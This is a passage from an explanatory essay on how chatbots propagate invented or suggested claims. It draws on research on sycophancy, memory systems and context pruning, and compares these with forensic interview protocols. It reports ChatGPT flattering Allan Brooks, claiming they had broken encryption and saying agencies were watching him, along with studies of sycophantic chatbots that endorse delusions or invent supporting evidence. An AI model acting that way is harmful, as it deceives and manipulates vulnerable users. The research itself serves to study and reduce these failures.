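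*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes enough of the messages to show what Brooks and ChatGPT each contributed. Brooks wrote that ordinary mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world" and suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful and told him leading thinkers were only beginning to say such things. It then proposed applying his theory to a well-known packing problem and to cryptography, and claimed the two of them had broken modern encryption. At its urging, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Two days later, it told him a security agency was probably watching him.

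Futurism reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for its honest view more than 50 times, but each answer came from the source he was trying to check. He also asked Google's Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable, and ChatGPT agreed. Brooks now seemed to have support from two chatbots, but Gemini's praise depended on the theory being viable, which was what he wanted to test.

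On 24 May Brooks tried again in a new Gemini chat. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini estimated the chance that it was real as close to zero. He passed messages between Gemini and ChatGPT for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

ChatGPT then explained at length why it had misled Brooks, but this is weak evidence because it came from the model being accused. Milton also gives some weight to an April 2025 update that let ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier chats. Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, had told it, for example, that he always felt destined for something greater. Such details may have helped it flatter him, but we can't tell from the messages what it would have written without the update, or what Brooks would have come to believe without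 ChatGPT.

### What the chat logs of 19 users show

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. A language model classified the messages, and on a sample it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, such as flattery or ready agreement. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how common such conversations are or how much sycophancy an ordinary one contains.

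Many of the same researchers then used these logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) to estimate who influences whom. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to endorse one, and the effect fades with every turn. The table gives the strength of each influence in log-odds and its half-life, which is the number of messages the affected speaker sends before the influence halves.

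| Influence | Strength | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it faded almost immediately. Influence also builds up when delusional messages follow one another closely. With this buildup included, the chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest of the four influences. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. This is consistent with the models building on their own earlier answers.

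This pattern has other explanations. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for an hour, delusional messages will follow one another even if none of them causes the next. The classifier's input also included the three messages before the one it was labelling, so a run of delusional messages may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dependence over time, which does not prove causation. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour with vulnerable people would be unethical.

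### Could a perfectly rational user avoid the spiral?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule without error. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she says which one she favours, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, and these facts support the true claim 60% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents the evidence that best supports the claim she just favoured.

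The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds for the claim it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more replies for the false claim than for the true one make her 99% sure of it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. She reached this point within 100 rounds in half of the simulated conversations with an always sycophantic chatbot, and in almost none with an impartial one. She calculates correctly but treats the sycophantic chatbot's replies as independent evidence, when they partly reflect her own last message.

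Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She was then most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because she could easily detect extreme sycophancy. The simulation cannot show how often real people spiral, but it does show that the process doesn't require a careless user.

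### How a saved note loses its hedge

Invented content can also return through saved notes, without the user repeating it. Some applications extract facts from a conversation and store them for later ones, and others summarise a long conversation to shorten it. Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, in *Manufactured Confidence*. For all five wordings Kwon tried, both products turned a casual remark about a fictional employee's promotion into an unqualified statement, with a date attached, that she was an administrator. A model that controlled access to a computer system then approved requests she had no right to make.

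The same thing happened when the remark had once been true. In one test, the employee had been an administrator, but the memory product never received the conversation in which she lost the role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 69% of her requests with mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's. When the correction was in the same conversation as the original remark, both products updated the note and the model approved none of her requests.

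To test whether the missing hedge was responsible, Kwon put differently worded notes directly into five models' contexts. When the note stated that the employee was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%, while "reportedly" made no difference in four of the five models. In a further test, telling the memory product to preserve the speaker's doubts reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10%. These scenarios were all artificial, so the rates do not measure how often this happens in real products.

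In those tests the user supplied the remark, but in *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to details that come from the model. They wrote long conversations for 20 invented users. The assistant sometimes mentioned something false about the user, who neither confirmed nor corrected it. The table compares how often five memory systems stored these false details with how often they stored the true ones they were supposed to keep.

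| Memory system | False details stored | True details stored |
|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 19% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 44% | 43% |
| Supermemory | 48% | 42% |
| MemOS | 55% | 74% |

Only MemOS stored true details clearly more often than false ones, and it also stored the most false ones. Memobase was best at keeping out false details, mainly because it stored so little. The conversations were synthetic and GPT-4o judged the results, but this is fairly direct evidence that a detail the model invents can be stored as a fact about the user when the user says nothing.

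Some agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) also write notes about their own failures and read them before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined 16 household tasks, run in a text simulation, on which a GPT-3.5 agent kept writing nearly the same note. None of its 121 notes named the right object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation repeated the correct task before every attempt.

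When the researchers deleted the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, after previously needing seven or eight. It still could not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes were not the main obstacle in those tasks. The paper's figures also need some caution, because it reports that the original agent took 7.6 attempts on average to solve these tasks but also that it solved none of them within ten.

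### Checking a note before saving it

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a check on each new entry. The program prompts a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports the entry, and saves the entry only if the average is at least 0.7. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.8, so the program would save that entry.

The researchers tested the method on a set of entries, half of which were false. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, the share of false entries among those saved fell from 50% to 1.2% on short synthetic texts, but only to 34.1% and 36.7% on two sets of real conversations. On the first of these sets, the checker also rejected 42% of the correct entries, often because the conversation only implied them. Other models did better, and two reduced the share of false entries on that set to about 19%. But the researchers had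 already put the correct version of each fact into memory, so the checker could compare each entry with it. In the boardroom example, the checker would have no correct version to use.

A consistently repeated error can pass this check. If the source text includes the model's earlier answer about a budget dispute, or the user's repetition of it, the text does support the entry, and the model may give it a high score all five times. Averaging removes random mistakes but not mistakes all five checks share. If each check is wrong 20% of the time and the mistakes are independent, most of the five will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five always make the same mistake, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. In Zhang and Li's tests on the synthetic texts, asking ten times instead of once improved precision by two percentage points at most, which suggests that the checks mostly shared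 their mistakes. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness.

Recording where each entry came from helps with part of the problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, give the example of a woman who mentions her first screenplay, then a later project, then her recent work. A model that reads these as separate notes may count three screenplays when there was only one. Their system stores exact quotations separately from claims and requires every claim to cite a quotation. It averaged 48.3 out of 100 on a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. But a quotation from the model's own earlier answer could meet the requirement. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a similar system, acknowledges that provenance "establishes source support, not external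 truth".

A separate source can expose an error that these checks miss. When Kwon let three models compare the false note about the employee with a staff directory, they made no wrong approvals and still granted the legitimate requests. The directory was always correct in this test. If someone had filled it in from the agent's notes, it would have contained the same error, and the comparison would not have exposed it.

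## Interview protocols that keep suggestion out

The models in Kwon's test could check a false note against a staff directory, but investigators often have nothing comparable. In many cases of suspected child abuse, the child is the only source of information, so the interviewer has to keep false details out of the account from the start. Psychologists and police forces have therefore developed interview protocols that set out what to ask and in what order.

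### Interviewing a child

The psychologist Michael Lamb and others developed the NICHD protocol at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. It gives interviewers actual sentences to say. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) explain why in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*. Professional bodies already agreed that interviewers should let children talk freely. Trained interviewers knew this and often believed they were doing it, but studies in six countries found that they rarely asked open questions.

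The most recent version is the *Revised Investigative Interview* (2021), from the International Society for the Prevention of Child Abuse and Neglect (ISPCAN). The interviewer checks that the recorder is on and gets the child talking about things he enjoys. She then explains ground rules and has him practise them. She tells him to say "I don't know" when he doesn't know something, then asks what she had for breakfast. If he guesses, she points out that he wasn't there. She also tells him to correct her mistakes, then suggests that he is a two-year-old girl and waits for him to object.

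Next, the child practises giving an account by describing a recent event, such as a birthday party, from beginning to end. The interviewer asks "And then what happened?" or asks him to say more about something he mentioned. This shows him how much detail she wants and gets him used to open questions before she asks about the subject of the investigation.

The interviewer then says that she wants to talk about why he is there, without mentioning abuse. If he doesn't bring it up, her prompts become more specific. She may refer to a bruise or a conversation he had with a teacher. Only the last prompts summarise the suspicion, and they do not name the suspect. The protocol allows the interviewer to introduce some information, but as late and as little as possible.

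Once the child has described an incident, the interviewer goes through the question types in the table in order. The examples are invented and are about a road accident.

| Type of question | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | First |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a car. Tell me more about the car." | After the first account |
| Directive | "What colour was the car?" | When open questions produce nothing more |
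| Option-posing | "Was anyone else in the car?" | Last, if something important is still missing |
| Suggestive | "The driver was angry, wasn't he?" | Never, if possible |

Before asking option-posing questions, the interviewer takes a short break to write them down and consider whether an open question could replace any of them. If the child answers yes to an option-posing question, she invites the child to say more, so that the account does not rest on a single word.

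### Protocols for adults

The American psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help willing witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the surroundings and their own mood at the time, because people tend to remember more when they mentally return to the original setting. The interviewer then asks the witness to report everything, including fragments that seem unimportant, but not to guess. Later, the interviewer may ask for the events in reverse order or from another person's viewpoint. Asking for another person's viewpoint is hard to reconcile with the instruction not to guess, since the witness may start to imagine what that person saw.

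Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE model in the early 1990s, after courts overturned several well-known convictions based on unreliable confessions. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. In the account stage, the interviewer lets the person give an account without interruption, clarifies it, and only then challenges it with other evidence. Officers use the model with both suspects and witnesses.

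Achieving Best Evidence, the British guidance for interviewing children and other vulnerable witnesses, also puts a free account before specific questions and treats leading questions as a last resort. A court can play the recorded interview in place of the witness's main testimony, so a jury hears the questions as well as the answers. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody* lists this guidance alongside the NICHD protocol and finds that most such guidelines rest on the same principles, though the NICHD protocol has the strongest research support.

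The Méndez Principles are named after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, who called for an international standard on questioning in 2016. Fifteen experts wrote it with more than 80 advisers and published it as the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021). They mainly wanted to replace coercion, but they also address suggestion. The experts warn that an interviewer who wants a confession is more likely to ask leading questions and to read the evidence as proof of guilt. Interviewers can also influence an account unintentionally, by making a sound that the other person takes for agreement or by summarising an answer badly.

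### The break-in again

Suppose the witness to the burglary is a neighbour who looked out of her window. An officer asks, "What did the burglar take?" She says it was probably a laptop. "Did he have it in a bag?" She thinks so. "Good, that helps," says the officer, and writes that she saw the burglar leave with a laptop in a bag. This time the officer's questions introduced the bag as well as the theft. His praise suggested that her guess was right, and his note left out her doubts.

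A second officer starts a recorder and tells the neighbour that it is fine not to know something. He then says, "Tell me everything you saw, from the beginning." She says she heard glass break and saw a man climb out of a window and run to the station. The officer says, "You mentioned a man climbing out of the window. Tell me more about that." She says he wore a dark coat and landed badly. The officer only then asks, "Was he carrying anything?" She doesn't know, because she saw only his back. The officer asks, "How do you know he ran to the station?" She realises that she doesn't know, and that she inferred it because he turned left, towards the station.

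No laptop comes up in the second interview, and the officer learns that the station was an inference. The question about carrying something does introduce an idea, but it is easy to answer with "no" or "I don't know", and the officer already has a free account to compare with the reply.

### Seven rules and their reasons

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Get a free account first | It shows what the witness could report before hearing specific questions. |
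| Introduce no detail the witness has not given | The witness may later remember the detail but forget that it came from the interviewer. |
| Permit "I don't know" | A witness who has to answer may invent something and later remember it as real. |
| Invite the witness to correct mistakes | Witnesses may otherwise accept a false presupposition out of politeness, or because they assume the interviewer knows better. |
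| Ask how the witness knows | People can often separate what they saw from what they heard or inferred, but may not do so unless someone asks. |
| Keep the interviewer ignorant of the expected answer where possible | Interviewers cannot hint at an answer they do not know. |
| Record everything verbatim | Anyone can then find out who mentioned a detail first. |

The protocols support some of the seven more than others. They all use free accounts, neutral questions and full records, and most tell witnesses that they can say they don't know or correct the interviewer. Asking how the witness knows is less standard, and keeping the interviewer ignorant is controversial. The revised NICHD interview partly covers how the witness knows by asking who else knows about the incident and what they discussed, since a parent's questions could have supplied a detail.

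In the carjacking experiment by Gombos and colleagues, students who could answer "I don't know" gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. An interviewer can recover some of this missing information with open questions, which let a witness report a partial memory without having to complete it.

Protocols also recommend warmth. Warmth is risky when it depends on the child's answer, as in the experiments where praise led children to make false accusations. *Effects of Interviewer Support on Children's Memory and Suggestibility* (2019), a meta-analysis of 15 studies, found that children resisted suggestive questions moderately better when the interviewer was supportive regardless of what they said. "Thank you for telling me" is therefore safe if the interviewer says it as readily after a denial as after an accusation.

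Many of the false confessions Garrett examined were hard to assess because police had recorded only the final statement. The Méndez Principles recommend video of the entire interview, with both people in the frame. A camera pointed only at the interviewee can distort how judges and juries see the exchange.

### Do the protocols improve real interviews?

Researchers in the United States, Britain, Israel and Canada have compared interviews with and without the NICHD protocol. The British study, *Use of a structured investigative protocol enhances the quality of investigative interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2009), examined police interviews with 100 alleged victims aged 4 to 13, half of them questioned by interviewers who followed the protocol. Across the field studies, interviewers using the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions and about half as many option-posing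 and suggestive ones. Preschool children gave about half of their relevant details, and more than 80% of their first disclosures of abuse, in reply to open prompts.

These large changes show that interviewers asked better questions, but they don't establish that children's answers were more accurate. The people who developed the protocol also ran much of the research. Even with the protocol, about a quarter of the details came from option-posing and suggestive questions.

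Accuracy is difficult to measure in real cases because researchers rarely know what happened. A Norwegian systematic review (Berg, 2019) found that open questions produced more accurate answers in six of seven studies, though in one of the six this was true only of older children. Four of the seven judged accuracy by scoring statements for features supposedly more common in true accounts. These include richness of detail, so the scores may favour answers to open questions whether or not they are true. The two studies that relied on confirmed cases and perpetrators' confessions are stronger, but only one of them found an advantage for open questions.

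Staged events avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what happened. In one experiment, 123 children took part in an event and were later interviewed using either the NICHD protocol or the Memorandum of Good Practice, the British guidance that preceded Achieving Best Evidence. The NICHD interviews produced more correct details, particularly in reply to invitations, and option-posing questions worked worst. However, the event was probably much less upsetting than abuse.

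The evidence for the cognitive interview comes mostly from the laboratory. A 1999 meta-analysis by Günter Köhnken and others combined 55 comparisons between cognitive and ordinary interviews, covering nearly 2,500 people. The cognitive interview greatly increased the number of correct details (by 0.87 standard deviations) and slightly increased the number of incorrect ones (by 0.28). Accuracy was similar, with 85% of details correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones. A 2010 update by Amina Memon and others also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

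An invented example shows why both numbers matter. An ordinary interview yields 40 details, of which 33 are correct and 7 are false. A cognitive interview yields 55, of which 47 are correct and 8 are false. The second account is slightly more reliable per detail and much more informative, but it gives the police one more false lead. The cognitive interview is therefore a good way to get more information from a witness, though it does little to remove errors.

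Repeating such an interview seems to do little harm. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, interviewed people twice about a film within nine days of their watching it. In the second interview, people recalled new details and made more errors, but the proportion of correct details did not change. Asking for a second free account does not imply that the first was wrong, the way repeating a leading question does.

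### Should the interviewer know the case?

Many guidelines recommend that police study a case before they interview a witness. Under the Méndez Principles, interviewers should review as much of the evidence as they can to learn which gaps to fill, and look for explanations other than their own to guard against bias. They should also plan when to reveal evidence, because a person who has already heard it may repeat it instead of recalling what happened.

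The alternative is blind interviewing, in which the interviewer knows little or nothing about the case. FIU News' *Ignorance is bliss when conducting witness interviews* describes a trial at Florida International University with nearly 350 people. Those playing witnesses watched a video of a crime. The interviewers each received a correct summary of it, an incorrect summary or no information. Blind interviewers got more correct information than correctly informed ones. Interviewers who think they already know what happened have less reason to keep asking, and the correctly informed ones tended to stop before they had collected everything.

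In a related experiment, researchers tested the witnesses again a week after the interview. Witnesses questioned by blind interviewers, who knew nothing about the case, recalled more than witnesses whose interviewers had received false information. They were also more accurate, but only if the researchers had told the interviewers to avoid suggestive questions. An interviewer who knows nothing about a case can still ask a question that presupposes a theft.

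The effect of case knowledge on an interview is less clear. In *The effect of pre-interview knowledge and instructions on interviewer memory*, case knowledge made no significant difference to the type or quality of the questions asked. But a week later, blind interviewers remembered the witness's account more accurately than informed ones. An informed interviewer may mix the file with the testimony when writing up the interview from memory. This is a strong argument for verbatim recording, which solves the problem whether or not the interviewer is blind.

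The interviewers in that experiment were students. A trained detective may be better at keeping an open mind, or may be more attached to a theory of the case. The evidence favours blind interviewing for the free account, where knowing the case helps little. It is less convincing for later questions, because an interviewer who doesn't know a bag is missing may not think to ask about luggage. A police force could have one officer take the free account and another, who knows the evidence, ask the follow-up questions.

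### Witnesses who say little

In a study of children aged four to six, open prompts produced nearly half of the information at every age, though older children gave more details overall. The usual objection to open questions is that some witnesses barely answer them, and practitioners told Lamb and colleagues that children in this age group needed more direct questions. The best prompts used an action the child had already mentioned, as in "Tell me more about the falling." Prompts about a period of time worked only from about the age of eight.

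A more recent study, *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, examined 256 interviews with children aged two to six. According to an abstract in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Question Types in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2025), nearly 70% of general invitations and 83% of cued ones produced relevant information. Yet interviewers usually gave only one invitation before turning to other types of question. All the cases went to prosecution, so the sample probably includes few children who said almost nothing. Even so, the study shows that interviewers often give up on open questions too early.

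Reluctance is a harder problem. More than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse in a formal interview, including some for whom there is clear evidence that it took place. Open questions do not help a child who has decided to keep quiet. Suggestive questions might get some of these children to talk, but they would also produce accusations from children who had not been abused. The revised protocol instead allows more time for building trust and, if necessary, a second or third meeting. Research on this version has found that children tend to be less reluctant when interviewers make supportive comments, and that less reluctant children tend to give more information.

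### Training that fades

Training often improves interviewers' knowledge without changing how they interview. *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) compared four ways of training 21 experienced interviewers. The study matched 96 interviews they conducted after training with 96 they had conducted before it. One group learned the theory, and another also practised a structured opening. The other two practised the full NICHD protocol and met monthly to discuss their interviews, and one of these also received individual feedback.

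Only the two groups with the full protocol and monthly meetings clearly improved, and individual feedback made no further difference. Since both groups had the script and the meetings, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. In a related study, interviewers asked fewer open questions and turned to focused ones sooner in the six months after supervision ended, which suggests that the script alone is not enough.

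Regular review can prevent this decline and may not require an expert supervisor. Stolzenberg reports on interviewers who evaluated their own and each other's work for ten weeks. The proportion of option-posing questions fell by 31%, the proportion of open invitations rose by 47%, and every interviewer improved. In Israel, all child interviewers must attend similar review sessions. People seem to drift back to ordinary conversation, where presuppositions are normal, unless someone keeps pointing it out.

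### Warning a witness who has already heard false details

A good interview cannot undo an earlier bad one, but the interviewer can warn the witness that some of what they heard may be wrong. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which people received such a warning just before the memory test. The table gives average results from experiments that compared a warning with no warning.

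| Measure | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original detail correct, after misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Original detail correct, without misinformation | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| False detail accepted, after misinformation | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| False detail accepted, without misinformation | 17.7% | 19.5% |

Misinformation lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points without a warning and by 8 with one. Most of this difference came from misled people answering more accurately when warned. Warnings might also make people doubt their accurate memories, but the 3-point drop among those who had not been misled was not statistically significant. The results suggest that many misled people still remember the right detail, or at least know enough to reject the wrong one.

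Some warnings said only that the account might contain errors, for example because an inexperienced police cadet had written it, while others said that it definitely did or named the false detail. More specific warnings were not significantly more effective, which is encouraging, because a real interviewer seldom knows what a witness has heard. In three studies, the experimenters explained why and how they had planted the false details, and no significant misinformation effect remained. This approach is promising but difficult to copy in real interviews, where nobody planned the misinformation.

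A larger and more recent meta-analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covers 480 studies with about 59,000 participants. It found an average misinformation effect of 0.735 standard deviations and confirms that later warnings reduce it. But Higham (2017) points out that later warnings eliminated the effect in some experiments and left a robust one in others.

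Warnings are more dependable when they come before the misinformation, probably because people can then spot it as they hear it. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that such warnings also help people who testify more than once. But the police can rarely warn a witness before a neighbour or a news report has supplied a false detail.

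Interviewers could take an account before the witness hears anything misleading. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave an early account to a person or a chatbot later reported fewer invented details than people who had given none. Children who had an NICHD interview about a science demonstration were also less likely to adopt misinformation afterwards, but asking other children only for free recall did not protect them.

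An early memory test can also make people more susceptible to misinformation they hear afterwards. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025) describe this effect, called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. The test may make people pay more attention to its topics when they come up again. In two other experiments on this effect, a warning soon after the misinformation helped, but a warning a day later did not. Across the 480 studies, testing people after the event made no significant difference to the misinformation effect. An early interview is still worthwhile because it creates a record that later suggestions can't change, even if the witness's memory remains vulnerable.

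Warnings may be least reliable when a witness tells the story freely. Blank and Launay found that people who had been warned still accepted more misinformation on recall tests than on recognition tests, though they caution that this may be a chance result. The finding fits Ackil and Zaragoza's experiment. Even after a warning, people who told the story in their own words often included details they had resisted inventing. Asking for a free account is the best way to question someone whose memory is uncontaminated, but if the memory already contains false details, the witness can report them just as fluently.

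There is less evidence on witnesses who contaminated their own accounts. Blank and Launay excluded experiments in which participants had partly generated the misinformation themselves, so their averages may not apply to a neighbour who mentioned a laptop only as a guess. A warning that someone else's report contained errors would give her little reason to doubt that detail. She would have to remember that she had guessed, and a recording of the first interview would be more reliable than her memory.

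## Removing or labelling the model's earlier answers

An officer who interviews the neighbour again should not read her guess about the laptop back to her, but the recording of the first interview should still contain it. A chat program, by contrast, sends the model all of its earlier answers at every turn, guesses included. Two interview rules therefore apply to the program's designer. To introduce no new detail, the designer would leave the model's earlier answers out of what the program sends. To record where each detail came from, the designer would keep those answers but label what each statement is based on. Either way, the user can still see the whole conversation on the screen.

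### Four shorter histories

Huang and colleagues compared the full history with four shorter versions in 350 real conversations. They used four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared each response with one written from the full history, judging its quality and whether it stayed on topic.

Suppose the user in the boardroom example has received the letter to shareholders and now writes "Make it shorter." The table shows what the model would read before that message. The last two columns show how many of the four models did as well, or nearly as well, with the shorter history as with the full one.

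| History | What the model reads | On topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turns only | The minutes and both requests, but no letter | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Last exchange | The request for a letter and the letter, but no minutes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| One-sentence summaries | The minutes, both requests and a sentence about each answer | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Nothing | Only "Make it shorter" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

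Summaries worked best overall and made the typical response about a quarter shorter. In one conversation, a user asked for a new function with a particular name and inputs. With the full history, the model reused code from its first answer instead of writing the function, but with summaries it wrote it as requested.

These scores measure response quality, not freedom from contamination. A one-sentence summary, like saved notes, can keep the invented budget dispute and lose any hedge. Keeping only the last exchange could be worse, because it keeps the letter containing the invented dispute and discards the minutes, the only evidence against the dispute.

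Keeping only the user's turns removes the model's inventions more reliably, but it makes responses worse when a user refers back to an answer. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of messages after the first made a new, self-contained request, such as asking for an imaginary Wes Anderson film after one by Christopher Nolan. The model's earlier answers made little difference for these requests. The rest were follow-ups, about half of which gave specific feedback. When GPT-5.2 responded to follow-ups without seeing its earlier answers, its responses won only about 30% of comparisons.

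The main experiment may make removal look worse than it would be in practice. The earlier answers in these conversations came from models such as GPT-4, and were probably better than what the small models would have written. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier answers instead, two of the four did better with those answers removed. The judge also read the earlier answers, so it may have favoured responses that agreed with them. A judge that saw only the user's messages rated removal more favourably, but it could not detect when a response had missed a reference to an earlier answer.

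Removing the model's earlier answers can help even when they were correct. In a maths problem given in pieces, a user told GPT-5.2 that four students drank 1.5 quarts of tea each, and then that 16 students drank two quarts each. The model had already calculated a total from the first group, but it started again with only the second and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. Checking the first answer for false statements would not have prevented this mistake. When the model's earlier answers were removed, it counted both groups.

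### Choosing when to remove

Since some messages need the earlier answers and others do not, Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide at each turn. It estimates the probability *P* that the judge would prefer a response written with the full history, then subtracts a penalty for length:

score = *P* − λ × (length of earlier answers / average length)

The program keeps the earlier answers if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In an invented example, if *P* is 0.5, the answers are twice the average length and λ is 0.1, the score is 0.3, so a program with a threshold of 0.25 would keep them. Raising λ removes more text but makes the program more likely to drop something the model needs.

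With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% as many tokens. Results were broadly similar when it was applied to the other three models without retraining. However, the filter's predictions were not very accurate, and it was trained on the judge's preferences rather than on examples of carried-over errors. If the judge rated a fluent letter highly even though it described an invented budget dispute, the filter would learn to keep the earlier answer that introduced the dispute.

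### Deleting the answers or training the model to resist them

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, received instructions piece by piece. They kept the user's messages and deleted all of the model's earlier replies. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on software commands, from 60% to 78% on maths and from 38% to 43% on databases. It also rose from 74% to 80% on programming, but that increase could have been due to chance.

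These gains are much larger than those Li and colleagues found when they replaced earlier answers with "Acknowledged", which recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Some of their five models were much newer, and those models' earlier answers were probably more often worth keeping. Both experiments also favour removal because the user's messages contain everything needed to solve the task.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the model to respond more as it would if its earlier answers were missing. The model first writes a reply with the full conversation in its context. A slowly updated copy of the model reads only the user's messages and calculates the probability it would give each token of that reply. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For the final answer, the copy also reads a complete restatement of the task.

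A reply counts for less when the two disagree strongly about it, because it may be too poor to learn from. Its weight is *m* / (*m* + *d*), where *d* is the disagreement on that reply and *m* is the median disagreement so far in the conversation. A reply with the median disagreement gets a weight of one half, and one with three times the median gets a quarter.

The training raised average accuracy on piecemeal instructions from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on complete instructions hardly changed (79.3% before and 78.6% after). Three other training methods reached between 53.0% and 57.6%. Llama-3.1-8B improved by a similar amount.

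Deleting the untrained model's answers gave an average of about 64%, although the scoring was slightly different. The main advantage of training may therefore be that the program can leave the earlier answers in the context, where a user can still refer to them. Zheng and colleagues did not test such references, and a model that has learned to give its own answers less weight might handle them badly.

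### Starting again from the user's requests

A program can also restart the conversation when the model seems to be in trouble. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used the model's uncertainty as the signal. For each token, they calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, *H* is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, *H* is only 0.06. The program averages *H* over each answer and compares it with the previous answer. When the average rises by more than a set amount, the model rewrites all of the user's messages so far as a single request. A fresh copy answers this request, and the conversation continues from there.

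The table shows average scores on five tasks. Repeating the user's earlier messages reminds the model of the task but leaves its own answers in the context.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Instruction in pieces | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| In pieces, with all repeated at every turn | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| In pieces, with all repeated at the end | 57.7 | 66.3 |
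| In pieces, with restarts | 71.8 | 75.6 |

The restarts probably don't explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 messages, and tasks averaged about six messages, so it restarted about once every eight or nine tasks. Even if every restart had turned a complete failure into a success, the score would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without restarts from Laban and colleagues' study instead of running those conversations again, so other differences between the experiments may account for the rest.

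They compared ways of timing the restarts on Llama-3.1-8B. On software commands, restarting when uncertainty rose improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for restarts at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones. On databases, restarting when uncertainty rose improved accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for fixed intervals, but it also restarted more than twice as often. With only 50 questions per task, these results are limited evidence that the timing matters.

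Uncertainty may also be a poor way to detect an invention that the model has already adopted. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty dropped sharply once it had begun a false claim. A model that has been writing about an invented budget dispute for three turns may continue confidently and never trigger a restart.

Rewriting a request may leave out a detail, and the smallest model had trouble rewriting requests that contained large tables. Rewriting may also present the user's false premise as fact. For example, "Why did the finance director resign?" could become "Explain the finance director's resignation and write to shareholders about it."

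### What disappears with the answers

Removing the model's earlier answers also removes anything useful in them, including corrections. Suppose the model in the audit conversation corrects its mistake by stating that the warehouse review never mentions an audit. If the program then deletes the model's answers, the correction is lost, but the user's question about the failed audit remains. The model could easily make the same mistake again.

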